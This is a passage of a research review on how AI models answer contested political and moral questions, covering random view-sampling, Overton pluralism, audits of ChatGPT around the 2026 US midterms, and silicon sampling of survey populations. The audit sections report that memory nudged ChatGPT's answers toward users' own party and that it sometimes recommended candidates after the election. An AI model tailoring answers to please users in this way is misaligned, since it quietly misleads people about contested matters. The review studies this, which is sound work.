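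Drawing a ballot at random gives everyone's view equal weight, however much they care about the outcome. Suppose 90 residents mildly favour closing the centre, and each gains 1 point if it closes and loses 1 if it doesn't. Another ten can't get there without a car, so each loses 20 points if it closes and gains 20 if it stays open. Closing the centre then has a total value of 90 − 200 = −110, and leaving it open has a value of +110. A random ballot closes it nine times in ten, for an average of −88. Majority rule always closes it and so does worse, at −110, which means this weakness of random ballots is not a reason to prefer majority rule.

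Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case. They found less extreme losses in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, AI responses and trolley problems. But some of the 2,387 people in the AI response data still fared worse than they would have under a model that chose blindly. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead propose maximising total benefit while guaranteeing each person a minimum, which lowers the average benefit.

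### What a single user gets

Under sampling, the public as a whole receives views in the right proportions, but each user gets only one view and can't see the rest. Elections by lottery raise a similar difficulty. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed filling a legislature by drawing one ballot in each district. Over many districts, the winners would be roughly in proportion to the votes, and they would then have to debate one another. Amar rejected the method for choosing a governor, because "one person cannot be cross-sectional". To the person asking, an assistant is much more like a governor than a legislature, since the 600 replies for yes and the 400 for no go to separate users and are never debated together.

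A defender of sampling can reply that people also hear other views from friends and newspapers. This is a fair reply for people who read widely, but it is weakest for those who get most of their political information from the assistant, and a one-sided answer matters most for them.

Users can discover that an assistant is sampling its view by asking the same question again. If it gives one view 60% of the time and the opposing view 40% of the time, the chance that three answers all agree is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, so a user who asks three times gets conflicting answers 72% of the time. Stray got conflicting answers after asking a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it wasn't a fundamental example of genocide, another that it might be one, and a third set out arguments for both positions. Stray thinks setting out both positions is probably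 the right default.

Amar rejected lottery voting on individual bills for a similar reason, since the losers could bring the same bill back the next day and hope for a better draw. A user who wants to hear yes can regenerate the answer until it is yes, which takes fewer than two tries on average.

An assistant has one name and one manner, so its users reasonably expect one set of opinions. People accept conflicting answers from three people because they know they are asking three different people.

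One argument against sampling a view is that it is insincere. Someone who says "I think the city should close its centre" implies that they have weighed the reasons and would say the same tomorrow. If the assistant says it because of a random draw, it misleads the user about where the opinion came from. The arguments that follow may be good, but the assistant would have argued the other side just as confidently if the draw had gone differently.

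One answer to this is that an assistant may have no opinions at all, so always saying yes is no more sincere than sampling a view. If so, that is a reason to avoid "I think" under every design. Another answer is that each sampled view does belong to somebody, since real residents hold it. The honest wording is then "many residents think", and a user who reads that will want to know what the others think.

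### Harmful views and the choice of population

A popular view can be false or harmful. Saunders limits lottery voting to disputes that aren't purely factual, but real opinions often mix values with factual beliefs. Suppose half of the opponents reject the plan because they wrongly believe it would ban ambulances from the centre. An assistant that sampled faithfully would repeat that claim to about 200 of the 1,000 users. It should argue against the plan without the false claim, but then it would no longer answer as the residents do.

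Somebody also has to decide whose views to sample. Suppose the city's 60/40 split comes from an inner city with 80% in favour and equally populous suburbs with 40% in favour. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a whole population and its subgroups are different targets, even when the figures come from the same survey. An assistant could give a suburban user yes 60% of the time, in proportion to the city's views, or 40% of the time, in proportion to the suburbs' views.

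Whether an assistant samples from the views of the whole city or of each user's own group affects public opinion, and neither choice is neutral. Suppose everyone gets answers in the citywide proportions, and one in twenty people who read a case against their own view changes sides. Support then falls from 80% to 79% in the inner city and rises from 40% to 41% in the suburbs. The city as a whole stays at 60%, but its two halves become more alike. Sampling from each user's own group would preserve the difference between them, but it would mostly tell people what their neighbours already think.

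For an assistant with users all over the world, it is hard even to list the populations whose views it might sample. They include the user's town, the user's country, everyone who uses the product, and humanity. Surveys also often include too few members of small groups to estimate their views reliably.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that developers already make such a choice, usually without saying so, when they decide who rates the training data. They would rather have the weights stated openly, but they acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever sets them, and they leave it to others to decide who that should be. Their reply shows that the problem isn't unique to sampling, but it doesn't make the choice any easier to defend.

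Giving all reasonable views requires less information than sampling one, because the developer needs a list of positions but not the share of people who hold each. Stray proposes a test for such replies, called maximum equal approval. The developer asks people on each side whether a reply fairly includes their view, then chooses the reply with the highest approval rate that all sides share. Each side counts equally, whether the split is 60/40 or 80/20. A sampled reply that argued only for yes would do badly on this test, since few opponents would find their view in it.

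On the most bitter questions, the best reply under this test might win approval from only 20% of each side, as Stray concedes, because people tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them. The test also requires somebody to decide which views are too marginal to include.

### Testing the repairs

Sorensen and colleagues suggest screening out unreasonable answers before sampling. If residents split 55/35/10 and the 10% want something abhorrent, the developer removes that answer and rescales the other two to about 61/39. Saunders suggests two ways to exclude options from votes. Courts can strike out options that violate people's rights, and a threshold, such as 10% of votes, can exclude options that only a few cranks support.

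These screens exclude different views. A popularity threshold can let through a cruel view that 30% of people hold and block a harmless one that 5% hold. The content of a view is the better test for an assistant, for the reason Saunders gives about extremists: their policies are wrong because they are unjust, not because few people support them. A floor is clearly worth having, but it doesn't answer any of the other objections to sampling. Mistakes in setting the floor also do more damage under sampling, because the user sees a bad view alone, whereas a reply with several views would also include criticism of it.

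The assistant could disclose the sampling by adding, "I picked this view at random from those that residents hold, and 40% of them share it." This answers the objection that sampling is insincere, because the user no longer mistakes the draw for a judgement. But the user still doesn't know why the other 60% disagree. One more paragraph would explain their reasons, and the reply would then have Overton pluralism. Disclosure makes sampling honest mainly because the assistant no longer presents the sampled view as a useful answer.

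The developer could sample one answer for each account and keep it. A user who asks three times would then get the same answer each time, and about 600 users would still get a case for yes and 400 a case for no. However, those 400 would have an assistant that argues for no whenever the subject comes up, and asking again would no longer show them that it has another answer.

With a separate draw for each issue, a user's assistant might support every new public service and oppose every tax that could pay for one. Copying all the opinions of one randomly drawn resident would be more coherent, but the user's assistant would then be permanently partisan.

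The assistant would also have to recognise when a user is repeating a question. Amar considered banning repeat votes on a bill and called the idea folly, because circumstances change and because nobody can say how much an amended bill must differ to count as new. Similarly, it isn't obvious whether the old draw should still apply if the user asks about closing the centre only in summer, or asks again after a new study of air quality.

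An assistant can report the percentages instead of sampling a view. A sentence such as "About 60% of residents say yes and 40% say no" is honest, gives every user the same answer, and shows the spread of opinion that sampling would hide. It is also short enough for a spoken reply, which weakens the argument for sampling when replies must be short.

But the user asked what the city should do, and the reply reports what residents think it should do. What residents think is a matter of fact that a survey can confirm or refute, so the rules for factual answers apply. If one user is told that residents split 60/40 and another is told that the same residents split 45/55 on the same date, at least one has been misinformed. The assistant should give its best estimate, with the date and margin of error, and say when no good survey exists.

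60% support doesn't make a policy right, so a resident who is trying to decide needs the reasons on each side. Adding the percentages helps, because two paragraphs of equal length could otherwise suggest that equal numbers of people hold each view.

### When the user asks for a side

Most of these objections concern the assistant choosing an answer and arguing for it when the user hasn't asked it to. Someone who asks whether the city should close its centre, for example, wants help with the question.

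A request such as "write the best case against closing the centre" calls instead for steerable pluralism. The user has picked the side and knows the result will be partial, so a one-sided reply misleads nobody. Every user who makes the request should get a case against closure, whatever share of residents agrees with it, though the assistant may still refuse to include false claims.

A user who says "pick a side" often means "tell me what you really think". Random sampling is least suitable here, because the user wants a judgement and would get a random answer presented as one. The assistant can instead explain how it weighs the reasons, if it has a stable view, or say that it has none. The wording of a question alone can also produce a verdict. In early tests for *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o often chose one of the two answers offered when the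 prompt didn't list a neutral option.

The user may also just need a side to argue, for a debating class, for example. In that case, a random pick is what they want. It should probably be a fair coin toss rather than a 60/40 draw, since the pick doesn't need to represent a population's views.

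## How assistants now answer contested questions and how users react

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. The update removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept the requirement to approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely to please the user.

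### OpenAI's rules for political questions

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example of how this rule applies to politics. A user who told the model "I'm a committed Democrat" asks in a later conversation about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The reply that OpenAI labels good explains that the decision limits this deference, that supporters think it restores judges' responsibility, and that critics expect weaker regulation and more lawsuits. The reply labelled bad opens by blaming the court's conservative majority for making the agencies' work harder.

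The good reply shows Overton pluralism, at least for the two main camps. An assistant that sampled one view per conversation would fit the rule poorly, because a user who asked about a court decision would get a perspective they hadn't requested. This objection wouldn't apply if the user explicitly asked the model to pick a side at random.

OpenAI does want its models to use what they know about a user in other cases. Infobae explains that when someone asks for help comparing job offers, the model may take into account that they once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets them correct it. A wish for predictable hours affects which job suits someone, unlike being a Democrat, which doesn't affect what a court decided. Two people can therefore get different advice about the same offers and both be well served.

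A request for voting advice falls between these two cases. A user who has often complained about the cost of childcare might ask which candidate to support. The candidates' childcare policies matter to this user, but a reply that covers nothing else could amount to campaigning. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples, arguably including the court decision, have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also contrasts the Model Spec, which consists of rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue.

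OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, so only tests can show what users actually receive.

### An audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy ran such a test between 31 October and 3 November 2026, in the last days before the US midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) gives the preliminary results. Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how surveys phrase the question. Most audits of political answers send questions to a model through a programming interface. This leaves out features that ordinary people use, including memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

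The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with close Senate races. Participants answered a survey about their party, their ideology and how they meant to vote. The researchers never shared these answers with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to support in the Texas race if the cost of living matters most.

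Every participant's account received each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

The repeats matter because ChatGPT's wording varies from one answer to the next, and its slant may shift a little too. Suppose two answers to the same person, both with memory off, score −1 and 0 by chance. If an answer with memory on then scores 0, it differs from the first by one point and matches the second. A study with only one answer with memory on and one with memory off could easily mistake chance for an effect of memory.

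The researchers therefore compared how far answers with memory differed from answers without it to how far two answers without memory differed from each other. The first gap was larger by 0.12 standard deviations on average, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Only this excess counts as an effect of memory, because the rest would have appeared if the same person had asked twice.

This comparison doesn't show which way memory moves the answers, so the researchers also checked whether answers shifted towards each participant's own party. Chance shifts in both directions would cancel out across many people. Turning memory on moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

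This effect is small, since the average answer was 0.71 points from neutral, several times the shift that memory caused. But it is in the direction that OpenAI's rule against silent filtering is meant to prevent, and it would be hard for a user to notice. The sources and tone were about the same with and without memory, so the difference seems to be in what the answers emphasised.

The study may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data. If ChatGPT tailored its answers to any of these, it would do so in both settings, so the comparison would not detect it.

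When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT normally set out each candidate's positions and left the choice to the user. Judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers.

### Voting advice after the election

The researchers repeated the test between 11 and 14 November with 167 users from the same five states. They put questions into the past tense where this made sense, so users now asked whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) compares the two rounds.

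| Measure | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-advice answers that recommended a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Average distance from neutral, voting advice | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |
| Average distance from neutral, all answers | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |
| Extra difference between answers when memory was on in only one | 0.12 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Shift towards the user's own party with memory on | 0.10 SD | 0.08 SD |

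In the second round, the shift towards the user's party was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (*p* = 0.07). But it was almost as large as in the first round, so this is weak evidence that anything changed.

The share of voting-advice answers that made a recommendation rose from about 0.3% to 5.5%. For example, when asked about corporate corruption in Texas, ChatGPT replied that the Democrat James Talarico was the closest match to the user's priorities, then gave a table of only Talarico's positions. Memory doesn't explain the increase, because half of the 34 recommendations came with memory on and half with it off.

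The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT became less cautious because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense. Either explanation would make sense if OpenAI had tied a rule to upcoming votes. After the election, ChatGPT's voting-advice answers also stopped citing Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects official voting information and whose data OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Before the election, 78% of them had cited it. The researchers can't show that this change caused the new recommendations.

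The 34 recommendations combine answers about different states and priorities, so the overall rate of about one in 18 may not be the chance that any given user would get a name rather than a neutral comparison. A few questions may have produced a name nearly every time, or many questions may have produced one occasionally. Asking again would be likely to change the reply only in the second case.

The recommendations also don't resemble distributional pluralism. The researchers describe all five states as toss-ups, so an assistant that sampled voters' choices would name the two parties' candidates about equally often, but ChatGPT mostly recommended Democrats. This doesn't prove bias, because each question stated a priority, and a Democrat may have been the closer match for someone who cares most about the cost of childcare. How well a candidate's platform matches a stated priority is partly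 a matter of fact, and it doesn't depend on what share of people vote for that candidate.

The answers about news show a similar pattern. On questions asked in both rounds, the average slant was −0.93 points in one and −0.92 in the other, nearly a full point towards the Democratic side. If ChatGPT had drawn its framing at random from evenly divided voters, the average would have been close to zero. Everyone who asked received a similar tilt, though the events themselves may account for part of it, since an accurate report can favour one side.

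### Answers that change from month to month

An assistant's answers can also change over time, because developers update their models. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November and collected more than 16 million answers (Tech Brew, 2025). They found abrupt changes on particular dates, even in models that had no internet access and whose settings should have removed randomness. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, some of these changes coincided with new versions of a model, but others had no visible cause.

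The same researchers found that GPT-4o's picture of the electorate depended on the topic. Its predictions implied that Trump supporters were more representative of voters when the questions were about taxes and inflation, and that Harris supporters were more representative when the questions were about education, immigration or racial equality. There was only one electorate, so at least some of these predictions must have been wrong. A developer who wanted to sample views in proportion to the electorate would have to correct such errors first.

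These changes make it hard to study what assistants told people in the past. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that a user who asks whether they can vote in a primary may get a different answer than they would have a week earlier, and that researchers usually can't recover the earlier answer. It argues for continuous monitoring instead of single audits. The Princeton results support this, since researchers who stopped their audit on election day would have concluded that ChatGPT almost never recommends a candidate.

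### Repeated verdicts on moral questions

It is hard to tell how much a model's own verdict varies when it can lay out several views, so researchers can make it choose one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

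For 200 of these dilemmas, they asked each model 15 times at a temperature of 0.4 and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts. This is 0 if all the verdicts are the same and 1 if all five are equally common:

$$NE=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the 15 replies that gave verdict *k*. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, Qwen 2.5 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157.

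If 14 verdicts on a dilemma are identical and one differs, the entropy is 0.152. DeepSeek V3's average is therefore about what it would be if one verdict in 15 differed on every dilemma. GPT-4.1 would reach its average if one verdict in 15 differed on 28% of the dilemmas and its verdicts were unanimous on the rest, or if its verdicts split eight to seven on one dilemma in ten and were unanimous on the others. The average alone is not enough to distinguish these patterns, but in either case most users with the same story would get the same verdict from GPT-4.1.

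The low temperature made the models' answers somewhat more consistent than they would be at a temperature of 1, and all four models are well behind today's best. The result still fits the narrower range of answers that post-training usually causes.

A model that gives the same verdict each time it judges a text may change that verdict when the same events are told differently. van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite the dilemmas without altering the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. Chance would explain about that many, since verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when the models judged the original text three times. But 24.3% of the verdicts changed when the rewrite removed the forum's style or told the story in the third person.

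Adding one sentence could also change how the models assigned blame. The models blamed narrators more if the narrators mentioned that most people thought they had overreacted. They often also blamed narrators more for insisting that they had done nothing wrong.

The format of the request mattered too. In another test, the models judged 1,200 texts under three request formats. Two formats asked for a set verdict but differed in layout, such as whether the explanation came first, and their verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. All three formats produced the same verdict in 35.7% of cases, but that figure probably exaggerates the problem. The third format had no instructions, so another model had to turn free-form advice into a verdict, and two people doing the same on a sample agreed only 66% of the time. The test also included equal numbers of each type of verdict, and verdicts are most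 likely to change in dilemmas where no one is to blame.

If two people with the same quarrel get different verdicts, the cause is therefore more likely to be how they described it than chance. This variation is worse than an open lottery in one way, because the odds depend on how well someone tells the story instead of being the same for everyone. The variation is also unrelated to how many people would blame each party.

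### Models that always recommend a lottery

In healthcare, some models repeatedly answered that the decision should be left to chance. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly. The models played the part of study participants, in ten separate sessions for each version of the case. Seven of them were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

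The models and people gave almost the same average rating of the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 respectively on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, while the models mostly chose to decide at random. Reasoning brought most model families closer to people on responsibility but not on who should get the kidney, where if anything it made the models favour a random choice more.

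A model that recommends a coin toss in every session does not vary its answers. To have distributional pluralism, it would have to give the kidney to the less culpable patient in most sessions, as most people did, and recommend a random choice only as often as people did. It is easy to confuse recommending a coin toss, which is a view about how to treat patients fairly, with using chance to choose which view to express.

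Hosseini and colleagues note that individual models showed little diversity and often gave their most common response in a majority of sessions. Ten sessions are enough to show that a single model doesn't behave like a varied group of people, even when its average score is right, but they are too few to measure rare answers. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten sessions.

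Models shouldn't necessarily match people's choices here, because a hospital may have good reasons not to penalise patients for their habits. Hosseini and colleagues don't necessarily advocate letting models make these decisions. But a hospital that consulted such a model would get an answer based on the same disputed principle every time.

### How people react to several answers

Assistants normally show one reply at a time, so the people in these audits and experiments had little reason to think about variation. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested what happens when people can see that variation. They suspected that a single confident reply makes a model look like a knowledgeable person, and that seeing several replies side by side would lead people to trust it more appropriately.

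The researchers recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each person one of four questions. Two were about facts (who invented the lightbulb, and whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn), one was a logic puzzle, and one asked for advice on work-life balance. Each participant first answered the question unaided, then saw GPT-4's replies in three forms: a single reply, ten replies, and ten replies with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. Half saw the single reply first and half last. After seeing each form, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the model and how human it seemed.

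The questionnaires showed no statistically significant differences. With 19 people divided among four questions, the study could have detected only very large effects, so visible variation may still affect trust.

The interviews were more informative, though reactions were mixed. Some participants who had the lightbulb question checked the ten replies against one another. One found them similar and concluded that the model was reliable. Another would have trusted it less if the replies had often disagreed on an obscure subject, but also thought the varied replies showed how much the model knew, whether or not every fact was true. Variation can therefore lower or raise trust, depending on whether people see it as disagreement or as extra knowledge.

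The logic puzzle shows the risk of relying on agreement. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten replies began by naming Keira, though one of these went on to conclude that it was Clarissa. Several participants noticed that the replies conflicted. Anyone who went with the majority would have been wrong. Repeated answers to science questions can also agree on a mistake.

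None of the experiment's four questions was politically contested. The advice question came closest, but few people would be upset to learn that an assistant gave someone else a different tip about work-life balance. Users may react quite differently if they learn that an assistant argued for car-free streets in one conversation and against them in another, but the experiment didn't test this.

The setting also differed from ordinary use. Participants were asked to imagine asking the same question on ten occasions, but they saw all the replies together and knew one model had produced them. In daily life, people are more likely to discover conflicting answers by chance, when they ask again a month later or compare answers with a friend. They may then suspect a mistake or manipulation before thinking of random sampling.

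The Princeton team measured how answers differed and in which direction, but not whether users noticed or minded. To test reactions directly, researchers could give people an assistant's view on a local dispute and then reveal that it had given others the opposite view. They could tell half the participants beforehand that the assistant picks its view at random. Comparing the two groups' trust before and after the reveal would show whether disclosure makes the inconsistency acceptable or just leads people to ignore the answer.

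## Simulating survey populations

Simulating a survey population is the clearest case for matching a distribution, because a pollster wants the whole set of answers rather than a single best one. If an assistant imitates a thousand voters and all of them agree, the pollster should worry. Someone who asks the assistant for its own view, however, may feel misled on learning that another user got the opposite one.

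For example, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education for the sake of future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it shouldn't be done. A model that always answers "top priority" gives the most common answer, but its total variation distance from the public's answers is 0.46, and a pollster using it learns nothing about the 46% who chose something else.

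The main objections to sampling a view in a conversation don't apply to simulated surveys. The pollster sees all the answers together, knows that they come from simulated people, and has named the target population. Even a false or offensive answer belongs in the results if real respondents give it.

A pollster can get the spread of answers from a model by questioning simulated voters one at a time and counting their answers, or by asking the model what percentage of voters would choose each option. The second is a factual question with one right answer, even though the topic is opinion.

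### Silicon sampling step by step

Researchers call the first approach silicon sampling. Argyle and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Out of One, Many*, using OpenAI's GPT-3. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025), Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, from details such as race, gender, age, ideology and party. For each backstory, the model predicted how that person had voted for president, or listed words the person might use to describe a political group. Argyle and colleagues then compared the model's totals with the real ones within groups such as supporters of one party.

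A typical version now works like this:

1. The researcher picks a respondent, either a real person from an existing survey or an invented one with a realistic combination of characteristics.
2. The researcher writes a short description of this person, called a persona.
3. The model receives the persona, a survey question and the answer options, and chooses one option as that person would.
4. A program repeats this with other personas, each in a fresh conversation, until it has enough answers.
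5. The program counts the answers and reports the percentages.

The third step has to involve chance. Two people of the same age, race, income and party often disagree, so a faithful model would sometimes give different answers for the same persona. If it always gives the same answer for a given persona, the results vary only because the personas differ.

In the city where 80% of inner-city residents and 40% of suburban residents want to close the centre to cars, overall support is 60% because the two groups are the same size. If the model gives every persona the most common answer in its area, all the inner-city personas say yes and all the suburban ones say no, so simulated support is 50%. That total is only ten points too low, but the model overstates support by 20 points in the inner city and understates it by 40 points in the suburbs.

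### A test on 100 Pew questions

Jang and colleagues, whose tests with coins and random numbers showed that assistants sample badly from a stated distribution, also tried silicon sampling on real surveys. They chose 100 Pew questions with five-point answer scales and wrote 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered each question once as each persona.

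The average total variation distance from the real results was 0.46. To see why, the researchers combined 20 of the questions with five personas and ran each of the 100 question-persona pairs 50 times. The model gave the same answer every time for 57 pairs, and in more than 90% of calls for 80 pairs.

The personas might have been the problem, since they didn't necessarily resemble the people who had answered a particular question. Jang and colleagues therefore drew new personas from each question's actual respondents, but the distance was 0.48, which was not significantly different.

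Then they dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, which took one call per question instead of 100. This described distribution was only 0.22 from the real results. Even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, its descriptions were off by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people, so the advantage didn't come only from the questions it described well.

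An error of 0.22 is still large. Correcting it would mean moving more than a fifth of the answers to another option, and few clients would pay for a poll that inaccurate.

Some projects need separate respondents, so Jang and colleagues also tried to make the simulated people vary more. For each call, a program randomly chose one of four option orders, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona. This cut the distance by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with no extra calls. In a smaller test on 13 questions, changing the order and the phrasing produced nearly all of the gain. Random changes to spaces, punctuation and opening words produced about an eighth of the gain, as did raising the temperature to 1.5.

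When answers are this concentrated, almost any added variation, even pure noise, brings them closer to those of a real population. Jang and colleagues argue that their variation is more than noise because it made the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans more realistic. With the varied prompts, the gap was in the right direction on 76% of the 25 questions they could check, up from 64%, a difference of only three questions. Better evidence comes from two small open models. Their pooled answers moved towards the distributions that the same models described, and ended up closer to those than to an even split.

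The method doesn't always help. On eight questions with only two options, it raised one small model's distance from 0.15 to 0.22. Nobody knows yet why reordering the options changes the answer of a model that otherwise repeats itself.

### Describing and sampling in newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models show the same pattern. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting human behaviour, including choices in economic experiments and answers to a personality questionnaire. Nine of its tasks compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers.

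They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how many answers would have to move along the scale and how far. If a tenth of respondents chose "agree" but the model puts their answers at "strongly agree", the distance is 0.1. If it puts them at "strongly disagree", three steps from "agree", the distance is 0.3. The total variation distance would be 0.1 in both cases.

In one task, the model receives a person's demographic details and predicts their answer to a personality item on a five-point scale. The table compares the distance from people's answers when the models answered person by person with the distance when they described the population's answers:

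| Model | Person by person | Described |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Resampling the human answers at random gives a distance of 0.26 through chance alone, so the three general-purpose models describe this population quite well.

Training a model on human behaviour can reverse this pattern, but it doesn't do so reliably. Centaur is a Llama model trained on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, and its person-by-person answers beat its descriptions on all nine tasks. Huang and colleagues say that models trained on human behaviour generally tend to do better person by person, but the other three specialised models they tested both ways did so on only three to five of the nine tasks.

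Centaur also comes closest to people in how much its answers vary. Across the nine tasks, the standard deviation of its answers was 93% of the human figure. For the leading general-purpose models it was between 53% and 70%, although the best of them were closer to the human average.

The same model ranked second of the 20 models at matching populations but 18th at predicting what each person would do. The two goals conflict because, as with factual questions, always giving the most likely answer is right more often than drawing answers in proportion to their probability. Choosing a model by its accuracy on individuals therefore tends to favour one whose answers vary too little. Li and colleagues suggest that training for accuracy pushes models towards the most common answer in the same way.

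### Why a good description can mislead

A described distribution can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared described distributions with the probabilities models give to the answer letters when they have to choose one. They measured how evenly the answers were spread, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). People's answers to three opinion surveys averaged 0.75. The letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.32, and the descriptions were somewhat too even, at 0.85.

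A model that describes opinion as too evenly split will match any population whose answers happen to be evenly split. When Liu and colleagues asked the open model OLMo-3.1 for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-best match among the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The percentages fitted well because Mongolians' answers were close to an even split.

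The same researchers' previous study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), found that the model's answers matched Mongolia's surprisingly well and suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals from regional media. The flatness of the answers is a simpler explanation.

The descriptions also often disagree with the models' own choices. When three models were asked to answer as a typical person from a given country, the top answer in their descriptions differed from the top answer in their letter probabilities on 37% of the World Values Survey questions. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the most common human answer, so describing does better mainly because it spreads the answers more realistically.

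Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight set so that the model's own top answer usually remains the most likely. In tests with six models, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.29 to 0.34. This is a poor method for a pollster, because it makes the estimate of public opinion less accurate in order to reflect what the model would say. It makes more sense for someone studying the model.

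Descriptions also fit some populations better than others. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1's percentages scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Those prompts didn't name a country, although a pollster's prompts would. For China, the score rose from 0.817 to 0.863 when the prompt asked for a Chinese respondent's view, and to 0.883 when the prompt was also in Chinese.

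### Training on survey distributions

A developer with real survey results can train a model to match them. The model reads a question with lettered options, and the program compares its probabilities for the letters with the percentages of people who chose each one. The loss for a question is

$$-\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log Q(v)$$

where *P*(*v*) is the share of people who chose option *v* and *Q*(*v*) is the model's probability for it. Ordinary training on a question with one correct answer would set *P* to 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. Here the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the survey's, for the same reason that next-word prediction preserves a 60/40 split. In the education example, the model would learn to put 53.8% on the first option and 3.9% on the last.

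A model is useful for simulating surveys only if it does well on questions it hasn't seen. Jo trained a very small Llama model, with one billion parameters, on 70% of a set of 1,506 Pew questions. On unseen questions from the same set, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13, while using the best single temperature for all the questions reduced it only to 0.17.

The gains also carried over between subjects. Jo trained copies of the model on one topic each, such as religion or the environment, and tested them on seven others. Results improved for nearly every combination. Results on questions about trust in institutions improved most after training on politics or COVID-19, probably because opinions on these subjects are correlated.

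However, training made the model score worse on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over the answer letters even when only one was right. Jo also trained a copy on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said. That copy did better on the knowledge test but began to cut stories short and tell jokes without the punchline. These results come from one tiny model, so larger ones may be less affected.

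*BehaviorBench* includes a larger experiment, with about 650,000 training examples from economic experiments, personality questionnaires and research papers. Training improved how well two models matched the distribution of responses in a population by 46% and 63%, but improved their predictions of individuals' responses by only 4% to 12%.

### Whether training beats a small survey

Someone who has survey answers to train a model on could instead publish those answers directly. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) point out that earlier research often did not compare these two options. They took small random samples from five large European, Chinese and worldwide surveys and tested which method came closest to the full results.

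The small samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135. Before any training, three models had distances six to seven times as large. After ordinary training on the samples, two of the models did only slightly better than the samples alone, at 0.119 and 0.121, and the third did slightly worse, at 0.139.

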